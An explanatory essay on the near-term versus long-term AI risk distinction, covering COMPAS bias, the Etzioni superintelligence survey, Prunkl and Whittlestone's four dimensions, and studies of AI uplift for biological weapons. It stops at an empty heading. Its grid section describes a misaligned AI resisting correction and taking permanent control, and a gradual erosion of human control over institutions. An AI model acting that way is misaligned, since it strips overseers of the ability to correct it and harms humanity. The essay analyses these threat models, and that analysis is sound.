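# Near-term and long-term AI risk: what the distinction confuses and what could replace it

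## Where did the split between near-term and long-term AI risk come from?

Researchers, journalists and officials have often sorted the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into near-term and long-term risks. Near-term risks are, roughly, harms that AI already causes or will cause soon, such as biased software, loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term risks are those expected from much more capable AI, above all the risk that humans lose control of it. The division became prominent around 2016, when researchers argued in public about which dangers deserved attention, and the labels came to describe the researchers as well as the risks.

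Software that predicts crime is a common example of a near-term risk. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016) examined one such program, COMPAS, which had scored over 7,000 people after their arrests in Florida's Broward County during 2013 and 2014. The reporters compared these risk scores with any new charges that the same people faced within two years. COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Judges used the scores. One in Wisconsin threw out a plea deal for a year in jail after seeing a defendant's score, and imposed two years in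 prison.

Loss of control is the usual example of a long-term risk. When the computer scientist Eric Horvitz founded a hundred-year programme of studies at Stanford University, he described speculation that machines far more intelligent than humans could stop acting as humans wish and threaten humanity (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). He did not endorse the prediction, but he wanted research on whether such outcomes were possible and what might prevent them.

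Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and narrow AI is AI for one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics research community works on fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. The AI safety community works on the reliability and control of AI, including catastrophic risks from advanced systems. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, though they drew on older work in the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering.

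### Early predictions and the turn to narrow AI

The disagreement is older than the two fields. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, traces its history in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which also tries to resolve it. He begins with early AI researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who expected machines to think at a human level before long. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Present-day worries about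 loss of control are largely worries that this condition won't be met.

The predictions failed. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, forecast in 1957 that a computer would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. During the slump known as the AI winter, most researchers gave up on human-level AI and built narrow systems for particular jobs. Baum traces the near-term faction to this period. Mainstream AI came to mean narrow AI, and its researchers developed some distaste for talk about the far future. Baum cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that colleagues avoided work on advanced AI for fear of losing their respectability.

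That attitude is visible in a study that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran in 2008 and 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports on three subgroups, including one for long-term outcomes and one for "shorter-term challenges", so the two headings were in use well before 2016. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The long-term subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to nearer problems that people could act on, though it did see value in research on verifying how complex systems behave. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists as members Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both spoke for the near-term side a few years later.

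Then, according to Baum, two things happened at about the same time. One was the rise of deep learning, a way of training large networks of simple computing units on data. On a well-known image recognition test where people have an error rate of about 5%, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. Results like these put AI into products, which made near-term issues pressing, and made the old predictions look less foolish. In a talk about five years after the 2008–09 panel (*Intelligence Explosion*), Bart Selman, who had chaired it with Horvitz, recalled that its members had seen no great urgency. Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

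The other development was a burst of attention to long-term AI, which Baum attributes mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to public warnings from celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Baum thinks the book's sober tone led people to take the subject seriously. The attention also provoked a backlash.

### The arguments of 2015 and 2016

At first, both labels could appear in one document without conflict. A 2015 conference led to an open letter, which over 8,000 people signed, and to a research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The agenda has separate parts for short-term priorities (jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, reliable software) and long-term ones. The long-term part opens by returning to a short-term problem, how to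 prove that a system will behave as its designers intend, and adds a harder version for systems that rewrite themselves. The agenda argues that few people could be confident that the chance of human-level AI was negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest early investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared preventing AI from "turning evil" with combating overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overcrowded and polluted in some hundreds of years, and people might die of it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but objected that nobody knew how to do useful work on a problem so far away. People often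 repeat the comparison as if Ng had called the danger impossible. Ng worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated the Mars comparison and the point about jobs at a conference in March 2016.

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made a different objection in a June 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences", and called this "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford's examples were sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that sort people, including the sentencing software that ProPublica had investigated a month earlier.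 Unlike Ng, who doubted that anyone could work usefully on the distant problem, Crawford objected that it drew attention away from people already subject to these systems. The op-ed's opening asserts this without documenting it. It shows that money and attention went to superintelligence, but that isn't yet evidence that they would otherwise have gone to discrimination.

The White House held a series of public events on AI in the same months. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, covered the first two for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and reported that many speakers wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. Etzioni opened the first event by arguing that jobs and privacy should come first and that there would be plenty of time for AGI later. When pressed by an audience member, Etzioni conceded that increasingly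 complex software would behave in unexpected ways. A workshop in June covered safety and control. The last event, in New York in July, had "Near-Term" in its title. Robohub, a robotics news site, described its scope as the next five to ten years, with social inequality and labor among its themes.

The official report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), followed in October. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates US science policy, judged that AGI was at least decades away and that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". The council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-to-medium-term policies whether or not those concerns were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and pay for some research on longer-term capabilities. The Machine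 Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit on the long-term side that works on the control of advanced AI, nevertheless called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and quoted the recommendation to fund that research.

### What Baum found behind the two positions

Baum (2016) had sketched the two groups in a magazine column that October. The later paper named them presentists, whose core claim is that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists, whose core claim is that it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. Baum admits that this is a generalization, since some experts accept both claims. The account of their motives is based on reading, watching and talking with the two groups, not on a survey.

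Baum finds that futurists come to their position by two separate routes. Some are scientists who want to build a general intelligence because that was the field's original dream, and who accept that their work may have little practical use for years. Others start from the ethical view that all human lives have equal value, arguably including the lives of people not yet born, who could far outnumber everyone alive today. They conclude that what happens to future generations matters enormously, and that certain kinds of AI could change it, for instance by taking over the world and killing everyone. Giving the far future this much moral weight is called longtermism. People who reason this way did not begin with an interest in AI, and they compare transformative AI with nuclear war or global warming more than with biased software. As Baum describes their view, any nonzero probability that AI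 will cause such a catastrophe makes the risk worth attention. That is a much stronger claim than the insurance argument of Russell and colleagues, who asked only for a modest investment against a non-negligible probability.

Baum points out that opposition to racially biased sentencing rests on the same principle as longtermism, that all people count equally. Crawford applies the principle across races among people now alive, while longtermists apply it across generations, which can make the sentencing of today's defendants look minor beside the fate of everyone who might ever live. Baum calls this ironic and says the ranking can seem harsh. But people can accept the principle without accepting the ranking. They may doubt that possible future people have the same claims as actual ones, or doubt, with Ng, that anyone today knows how to help them. The ranking also depends on a guess that present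 cases of racial bias will have little effect in the long run, which Baum describes only as possible.

The presentists' motives are more ordinary. In Baum's view, most AI researchers work on near-term systems because they can build and test them, and because their profession rewards work that their peers think has intellectual merit. Speculation about superintelligence is untestable and reminds them of earlier cycles of hype and disappointment, so some resent any mention of it. Many think dealing with AI's effects on society is someone else's job. Those who do take up social questions choose the ones that present systems raise, and politicians and the public are ready to listen because they already tend to prefer near-term issues.

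Each faction therefore included people with little in common. The futurists could be engineers who wanted to build AGI or philosophers who feared it. Among the presentists were Ng, who was selling AI, and Crawford, who was criticizing what companies sold. Baum then proposed a different division, between those who care about AI's effects on society and those who pursue AI for its own sake.

### One pair of labels for issues and for people

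By the end of the decade, writers were using the labels to distinguish both two kinds of issue and two communities, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) observed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. "Near-term" issues covered privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons, while "long-term" issues covered AGI and superintelligence and, later, the effects of advanced AI on international security and the balance of power. The two communities were hostile to each other. Some people on the near-term side called the other side's concerns overblown, and some on the long-term side thought their problems were far more important than any others.

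More recent writing tends to call the camps AI ethics and AI safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, defines the AI ethics community by its focus on immediate impacts and the AI safety community by its concern with existential threats, which is the old distinction under new names. These names fit Baum's factions only loosely, because most of the presentists were computer scientists building narrow systems, and few of them would have described their field as AI ethics.

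Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), accepted that there were two sets of issues and "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", and argued that it was a mistake to see the issues as disconnected. They gave each community a reason to follow the other's work. Those who care about the long term should look to the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Technology can be path-dependent, so that decisions made today narrow the choices open to people later. Those who care about the short term, for their part, could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning that the other group does. (By "long-termists" Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mean people who work on longer-term concerns, whether or not they hold the moral view called longtermism.)

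The reason for people worried about superintelligence is the stronger of the two. If early decisions shape later ones, they have a direct stake in how governments and companies handle AI now. Around the time of the White House events, for example, Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led an ethics advisory panel at the AI company Lucid, told Conn that finding ways to make today's machine decisions transparent would help make future systems clearer. The reason for short-termists offers them a useful method but no cause to think that superintelligence matters. A person could accept both reasons and still hold Crawford's view of where the next research grant should go. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also kept the two labels. A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that the labels described two sets of issues at all, because people used them to talk about at least four different things.

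## What do the two labels run together?

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that people who study AI's effects on society have different priorities and that it helps to have words for the differences, but they argue that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor choices. Writers use the pair for when a problem arises, how advanced the AI behind it is, how well people understand it, how bad it is and how many people it affects, and how long its consequences last. Someone who calls a risk long-term may mean one or several of these, and the listener often can't tell which.

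Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels hide differences within each camp and make each more likely to misjudge what the other believes. For example, one group may study today's AI because it wants to help people alive now, another because it thinks advanced AI is too far off or too hard to predict, and a third because it thinks today's problems are as serious as any to come.

### How single authors change the meaning

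Their clearest example comes from a 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at Oxford. Brundage defined short-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". Because the definitions use different criteria, some issues meet both and others meet neither. Automated surveillance, one of his short-term examples, meets both because it exists today and would grow with more advanced AI. A harm that the AI of 2017 would cause only decades later meets neither.

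Brundage's wording shifts more than Prunkl and Whittlestone point out. He brings in duration in the guide's next sentence, which says that long-term issues will have "very long-lasting consequences". He brings in size when he lists "relatively small-scale worker displacement" among the short-term examples. A few paragraphs later he brings in certainty, remarking that people can be surer a problem is real if it already exists. Brundage is a careful writer who warned readers that the distinction was "not very solid", yet he uses all five meanings within one short passage.

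Prunkl and Whittlestone collect quotations like these from five publications in a table. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described one set of issues as "immediate or imminent" and the other as "less certain", which shifts the measure from date to certainty. Parson, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) openly used two measures in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, where they described two clusters of research "separated in time horizon and the anticipated scale of impacts".

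Other entries in the table are weaker evidence. Baum is consistent, since the presentist and futurist claims both concern the kind of AI. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Krakovna uses the phrase "problem X that we are facing today" to report a complaint often heard from other people, not to define a term. Five publications are too few to show how common the confusion was, but they do show that it happened, sometimes within a single definition.

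One cell of the table is empty because Prunkl and Whittlestone found a definition of "long-term" that refers to severity ("existential risks") but none that defines near-term issues as small ones. Crawford would probably not have called racial bias in sentencing a small issue.

### Four dimensions, or five

Prunkl and Whittlestone sort the meanings into four dimensions. Each is a choice about what to research:

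- *Capabilities*: the effects of current AI systems, or those of much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: immediate effects on society, or possible effects much further into the future.
- *Certainty*: effects that are fairly certain and well understood, or more speculative ones.
- *Extremity*: effects of every size, or mainly those that may be very large. (Severity is the plainer word.)

All four are matters of degree. AI can become much more advanced without coming near superintelligence, and its effects in five or ten years fall between immediate and remote.

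Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two interpretations of the word "term", because both relate to time. A long-term issue could be one that comes from AI nobody has built yet, or one whose effects are far in the future. Certainty and extremity aren't tied to time in this way, since even a huge disaster could happen tomorrow, so they class these as motives for choosing one problem over another. For example, the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that gives priority to risks from advanced AI, explained that it was more interested in developments that would "affect more people and more deeply". People who prefer problems they can already observe tend to call the other kind too speculative.

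These motives conflict because nobody has seen most of the largest harms that people can imagine. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect this conflict is a central cause of the split between the two communities. If they are right, a better estimate of when advanced AI will arrive would not end the disagreement, because it was never mainly about time.

Their sorting of motives has no separate dimension for tractability, though, the term people who set research priorities use for how much working on a problem would help. They use Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars twice, once as an example of preferring certainty and once as an example of doubting that anyone can do productive work on the problem, which was Ng's main point. Those objections are separate, because a town can be unsure whether a flood will come and still know exactly how to build a levee.

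The bigger difficulty is with the dimension called impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone first list five things that the labels confuse, including when an issue arises and how long its consequences last. They later define only four dimensions, and impacts has to cover both timing and duration. Yet when a harm starts and how long it lasts can vary separately. A future AI system might shut down a hospital's computers in 2060 for less than a day. A government that uses present-day software to build a file on every citizen starts a harm now that could outlast everyone in the files. Either could count as an effect "much further into the future", the first because it starts late and the second because it lasts so long.

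An impact's starting date determines how much time there is to prepare, while its duration affects how much is at stake and whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. Prunkl and Whittlestone's own argument also depends on separating the two. They ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences" for inequality. These injustices have already started, so they count as a long-term impact only because of how long they might last.

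### Sixteen combinations and three cases

If each of the four dimensions had only two values, there would be 16 combinations. "Near-term" usually refers to the combination of current AI, immediate effects, good evidence and limited severity, and "long-term" to the combination of advanced AI, distant effects, weak evidence and extreme severity. The other 14 have no name. They include combinations of current AI and extreme harm, which would cover help with making biological weapons if existing systems can give it. Splitting impacts into onset and duration would raise the total to 32.

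Some of the 16 combinations may be impossible, depending on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. An effect can't come before its cause, so anyone who believes that advanced AI is decades away can rule out the four combinations in which it has immediate effects, which leaves 12. Anyone who thinks it could arrive within a few years has to keep all 16.

The count also defines extremity differently from Prunkl and Whittlestone. They contrast studying harms of every size with studying only the largest, which describes a researcher's policy rather than a property of any risk. Placing risks on the grid requires a scale of severity from limited to extreme. With that change, and with onset and duration treated separately, three familiar dangers are classified as follows.

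| | Biased decision software | Slow erosion of human control over institutions | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current and somewhat better | Able to defeat human efforts to stop it |
| Onset | Already here | Gradual, perhaps under way | Whenever such AI exists |
| Duration | Months or years for a person, perhaps generations for a society | Long, and hard to reverse | Permanent, if the AI keeps control |
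| Certainty | High for the present harm, low for the lasting effects | Low for the outcome | Low, with experts divided |
| Severity | Serious for those affected, not a threat to humanity | Anywhere from moderate to extreme | Extreme |

Biased software is the standard near-term issue, and for an individual defendant the label fits in every respect. COMPAS was scoring people in Florida in 2013, so the capability and the harm are both in the past. A Wisconsin defendant whose plea deal collapsed got two years in prison, which is a serious harm but a temporary one. The evidence is good for this subject because ProPublica could compare scores with later criminal charges, although the company that made COMPAS disputed what the comparison meant.

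The effect on a whole society is much less clear. Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that algorithmic bias could combine with unemployment and the growing power of technology companies to "lock in much more extreme global inequality". That danger starts with the same software that led to the defendant's two years in prison, but it would last longer and hurt more people, and the evidence for it is far weaker. It makes sense to treat it as a separate risk. Calling the whole subject near-term hides that risk, but long-term is also the wrong label when the defendant is already in prison.

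The gradual loss of human control over institutions is harder to picture because it has no central event. A court might adopt a scoring program to save time, then cut the staff who interview defendants, then find that no one left can judge a case without the score. Welfare offices, banks and ministries could become dependent on software in the same way. Each step needs only software that is good at one task, and each might look sensible to the people who take it. The process would be hard to reverse because people would have lost the skills to work without the software.

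The Cambridge initiative describes other ways institutions could weaken: fake online personas run by language models could corrupt the information that democracies depend on, and rapid change in many industries could strain treaties. Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative" for existential catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms. It is very uncertain whether any of this would end in catastrophe. We can see people handing over decisions, but the final loss of control is a guess. The case looks near-term in its capabilities and onset but long-term in its duration and certainty, and its severity depends on how far the process goes, so neither label helps.

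A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. To take over, it would have to be capable enough to resist correction, and if it succeeded, people might never regain control. The evidence for this risk is indirect, since no takeover has happened. Of the three cases, this one fits the long-term label best. Of everything the label implies, though, distance in time fits least, because nothing in the scenario determines when a takeover would happen. Brundage cautioned in 2017 that the issues he called long-term might "arise sooner than many expect". If they did, the danger would be just as severe and depend just as much on advanced AI, but it would no longer be long-term.

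### The neglected part of the map

Prunkl and Whittlestone plot AI's capabilities against its impacts, with current AI on the left and advanced AI on the right, immediate effects at the bottom and far-future effects at the top. They place research groups on the plot as well as issues. They put the AI Now Institute, whose 2018 report Crawford helped to write, in the bottom left corner, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford across the top. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where Whittlestone worked, covers a wider area.

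They put their own research in the upper left, where AI that exists now or will fairly soon has effects over the medium to long term, and they say they chose this area mainly because others had neglected it. The labels may well have contributed to that neglect. If "long-term" means advanced AI, people who study the long term will pass over the lasting effects of ordinary AI, while those who do study ordinary AI will be busy with its effects today. Besides inequality, Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of privacy: applications that need a lot of data are beginning to change what people expect to keep private, and nobody knows where that will lead.

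The Cambridge initiative argues on practical grounds for looking 5 to 15 years ahead. In its view, work on present harms tends to react to scandals, such as the discovery of racial bias in software that rates offenders, while work on human-level AI is too abstract to guide decisions today. This is a form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young and hard to change by the time they are clear. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both problems, because present trends would still be a guide and bad arrangements would not yet be entrenched.

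Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Parson and colleagues for the claim that the upper left was neglected, but they give no count of papers, grants or researchers. The upper left is also their own field, so they have an interest in whether it is seen as neglected. Some people also had a reason to stay away besides confusion over words. Brundage judged that most policy decisions about narrow AI were "unlikely to have extremely long-lasting implications in and of themselves", though he thought working on them was still worthwhile as practice for decisions about more powerful systems.

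Part of this disagreement comes from another ambiguity. A sociologist who calls inequality "very long-lasting" might mean that it persists for several decades, while a longtermist might mean centuries at least, and possibly millions of years. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not say which they mean. They ask whether the effects could be irreversible, but do not describe a mechanism that would keep today's biased software influential for centuries. Lock-in, the Cambridge initiative's word, is a candidate, but someone would have to show why later generations could not undo the damage, as earlier ones have undone some entrenched injustices. Without that explanation, anyone who cares about the next fifty years has good reason to work on problems in the upper left of the plot, but longtermists have little reason to switch to them.

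The problem with impacts also affects the plot. Biased software belongs at the bottom left with AI Now if it is placed by when its impact begins, but it might belong at the top left with Prunkl and Whittlestone if it is placed by how long that impact lasts. Two groups studying the same program could therefore appear far apart.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the 25-year question

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a dispute from 2016 to show that the labels cause misunderstanding. In March of that year, the AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers in the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied,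 or 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote in MIT Technology Review that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although the survey had asked only about timing.

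Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's book expressly did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Bostrom even thought that the experts in his own surveys had given too little weight to late dates. He argued that superintelligence could have terrible consequences and that people should start on the problem well in advance. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who saw no threat.

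Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about danger. Among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change because they are more than 25 years away. They noted that Etzioni's own figures could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

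In the grid's terms, Etzioni answered a claim about severity with evidence about onset. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on superintelligence then. They suggest that seeing the field as two opposed camps may lead researchers like these to make unfounded assumptions about each other and miss the real argument.

The exchange shows how easily people take "far off" to mean "not dangerous", but it is weaker evidence that the labels caused this confusion. Etzioni's article, as reproduced on the text-to-speech site Woord, doesn't contain the words "near-term" or "long-term". He lists the potential risk of superintelligence among the "valid concerns" about AI and concludes only that the data don't support predictions of its early arrival, a much milder claim than the headline. Dafoe and Russell blamed a badly designed survey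 and a misreading of its results.

In Baum's simpler description of the dispute, Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention now, and Dafoe and Russell thought it could be. On that reading, they understood each other well enough but disagreed about when to begin work on a distant problem. Etzioni's published response fits this. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He gave no sign of changing his mind about the rest, and wrote that "time will tell". Clearer terms would have spared readers of that headline some confusion, but they probably wouldn't have persuaded Etzioni.

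### Correlated dimensions and missing values

A defender of the old labels can reply that the dimensions are correlated, since more advanced AI will mostly come later, will be harder to predict and could do more damage. If the four dimensions always varied together, only two of the 16 combinations would occur, and two labels would be enough. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly agree. They write that the dimensions are not entirely independent, since a researcher who wants to study very large effects may have to accept speculative questions. They also describe "near-term" and "long-term" as names for clusters of issues, and object only to giving the clusters too much prominence.

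Brundage defended his own definitions similarly, calling the distinction a "useful preliminary" one because it reflected the common view that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term but would have lasting effects if it came. This is a reasonable case for a shorthand, but the shorthand depends on people sharing that forecast. Once some of them come to expect human-level AI soon, a listener can no longer infer from "long-term" both how advanced the AI is and when it will arrive.

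Prunkl and Whittlestone did not measure how closely the dimensions are correlated, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, since the answer depends on which issues go on the list. But even if the correlation is strong, the labels would still be unsuitable for some purposes. A person who infers "limited harm" from "near-term" will be right about most of the usual examples but badly wrong about the exceptions, and missing a risk that needs only current AI but could still be catastrophic is a serious mistake. Someone introducing the subject to students can accept that chance of error, but an official deciding which systems to test before release should not.

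The grid's other main weakness, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge, is that it leaves out moral disagreements. Some people believe we owe more to those alive now than to those who might live later, and others give priority to whoever is worst off. Because of such beliefs, two researchers could agree on where every risk falls along all four dimensions and still choose different work. Similarly, Krakovna observed that AI researchers who care most about social justice tend to work on algorithmic bias, while those who care most about the long-term future tend to work on superintelligence.

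Moral beliefs alone don't settle the choice, however. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who puts the worst off first to work on global fairness or social justice, whatever that person thinks about certainty and extremity. That is likely, but it doesn't follow from the moral belief alone. If future people count equally, and if an early death is worse than the disadvantages that fairness work could relieve, then preventing human extinction might be the best way to help the worst off. The same could be true of preventing a catastrophe that would leave many people suffering more than anyone does today. Concern for the worst off leads to work on biased software only when combined with further beliefs about who counts and what can happen to them.

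The four dimensions also leave out factual beliefs. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention beliefs about how fast AI will progress, whether it will advance in sudden jumps, and how well anyone can forecast or influence the future. Someone who expects a sudden jump within a few years will think preparation is urgent, while someone who expects slow progress may think there is time to deal with today's problems first. The dimensions can therefore show what a researcher works on and some of the reasons, but they can't fully explain a disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge this limit of their plot, and hope that arguing over where to place things on it will reveal the deeper reasons.

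### What they recommended

Their three recommendations are about how researchers describe their work:

- *Say what "near-term" or "long-term" means.* In particular, separate immediate from long-term effects on society, and current from much more advanced AI, and treat both as matters of degree.
- *State the assumptions behind a choice of topic.* Prunkl and Whittlestone praise a 2018 research agenda by Dafoe for announcing its focus on extreme risks, though they wish he had explained the reasoning further. They also praise Parson and colleagues, who said that they worked on the intermediate scale because it suited their expertise and got less attention.
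- *Try to understand why others choose differently.* Conferences, workshops and journals could give people a place to argue about it.

The first recommendation covers only capabilities and impacts. A researcher could follow it exactly and still leave readers unsure whether an "immediate" harm is well documented or only feared. The second would fill that gap, but following it takes more effort, and perhaps more candour than funders usually reward in grant applications.

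Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped to make collaboration more common and less hostile, make research agendas more consistent and coherent, and help people discover neglected topics, but they did not test whether any of this would happen. The discovery of neglected topics is the most plausible benefit, since a grid with empty squares prompts people to ask what might go in them. A new vocabulary is less likely to reduce hostility. Crawford's complaint that superintelligence drew attention away from discrimination would be just as strong if she had phrased it in terms of capabilities and certainty.

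The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called the paper "much needed" and praised the "concrete language and tools" it gave people for discussing each other's work. The summary also contains a small misunderstanding of the kind the paper was meant to prevent. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed "race dynamics" among the long-term issues. In writing on advanced AI, that phrase usually means competition between developers to build it first, but the summary changed it to "race relations".

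## Is AI help with biological weapons a near-term or a long-term risk?

Current AI combined with extreme harm is one of the 14 combinations that neither label covers. The clearest example is the danger that someone will use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. This risk fits the near-term label in that companies already sell the models and an attack could happen soon. It also resembles the risks people call long-term, because an attack could kill a very large number of people and experts disagree about how much the models would help. Companies and outside researchers have tested for the danger since 2023, so we can follow how the evidence changed.

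Most of the tests measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other tools, usually the internet. Suppose 10 in 100 people can complete a task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 can complete it if they also have a language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. The uplift is then 1.5-fold. A model can answer many questions correctly and still give no uplift if people can easily find the same facts elsewhere.

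The main concern is novice uplift, which means help for people with little or no scientific training. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the phrase about its upcoming models. A tool that makes trained virologists faster barely changes the number of people who could carry out an attack, but a tool that replaces some of the training a virologist needs increases that number.

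### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI's risks fell into three "buckets" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Short-term risks came from current or imminent systems, and included bias, false statements and breaches of privacy or copyright. Medium-term risks would arise in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science for someone to misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks concerned where AI was "ultimately going", including systems so autonomous that people might struggle to control them.

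Amodei defined the first two buckets by date but the third by what the AI could do, the same switch Brundage had made in 2017. He also admitted that some concerns, such as the effect on jobs, didn't fit in a single bucket and would probably take a different form in each period.

Amodei wanted the senators to focus on biology. Anthropic had spent six months studying the biological risks of AI with biosecurity experts. They found that models at the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge that an attacker wouldn't find on Google or in textbooks, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from recent progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings in public and offered the senators private briefings, so the public could not check them.

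In his spoken remarks, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, Amodei said that the risk of AI help with biological weapons combined "imminence and severity". He had to add severity to explain why this risk should come first, because the label "medium-term" covered only its timing.

His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. He defined short-term risks as those that current systems pose. If the forecast was right, biological misuse has moved into the short-term category alongside copyright, although an attack would be no less deadly than it would have been in 2023.

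### The first experiments

Two studies published in January 2024 found that AI gave little added help with biological weapons. One of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024), describes an exercise at RAND, a US research institute, in which teams of experts played terrorists planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). The models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", according to RAND's summary.

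OpenAI tested how accurately biology experts and students answered questions with and without its GPT-4 model. Its report, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as definitive. By Walsh's count, the RAND exercise had just 15 teams, so only a large difference between them would have stood out from ordinary variation. Both studies also used models that developers have long since replaced, so the studies are useful mainly as a baseline.

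### Test scores and precautions in 2025

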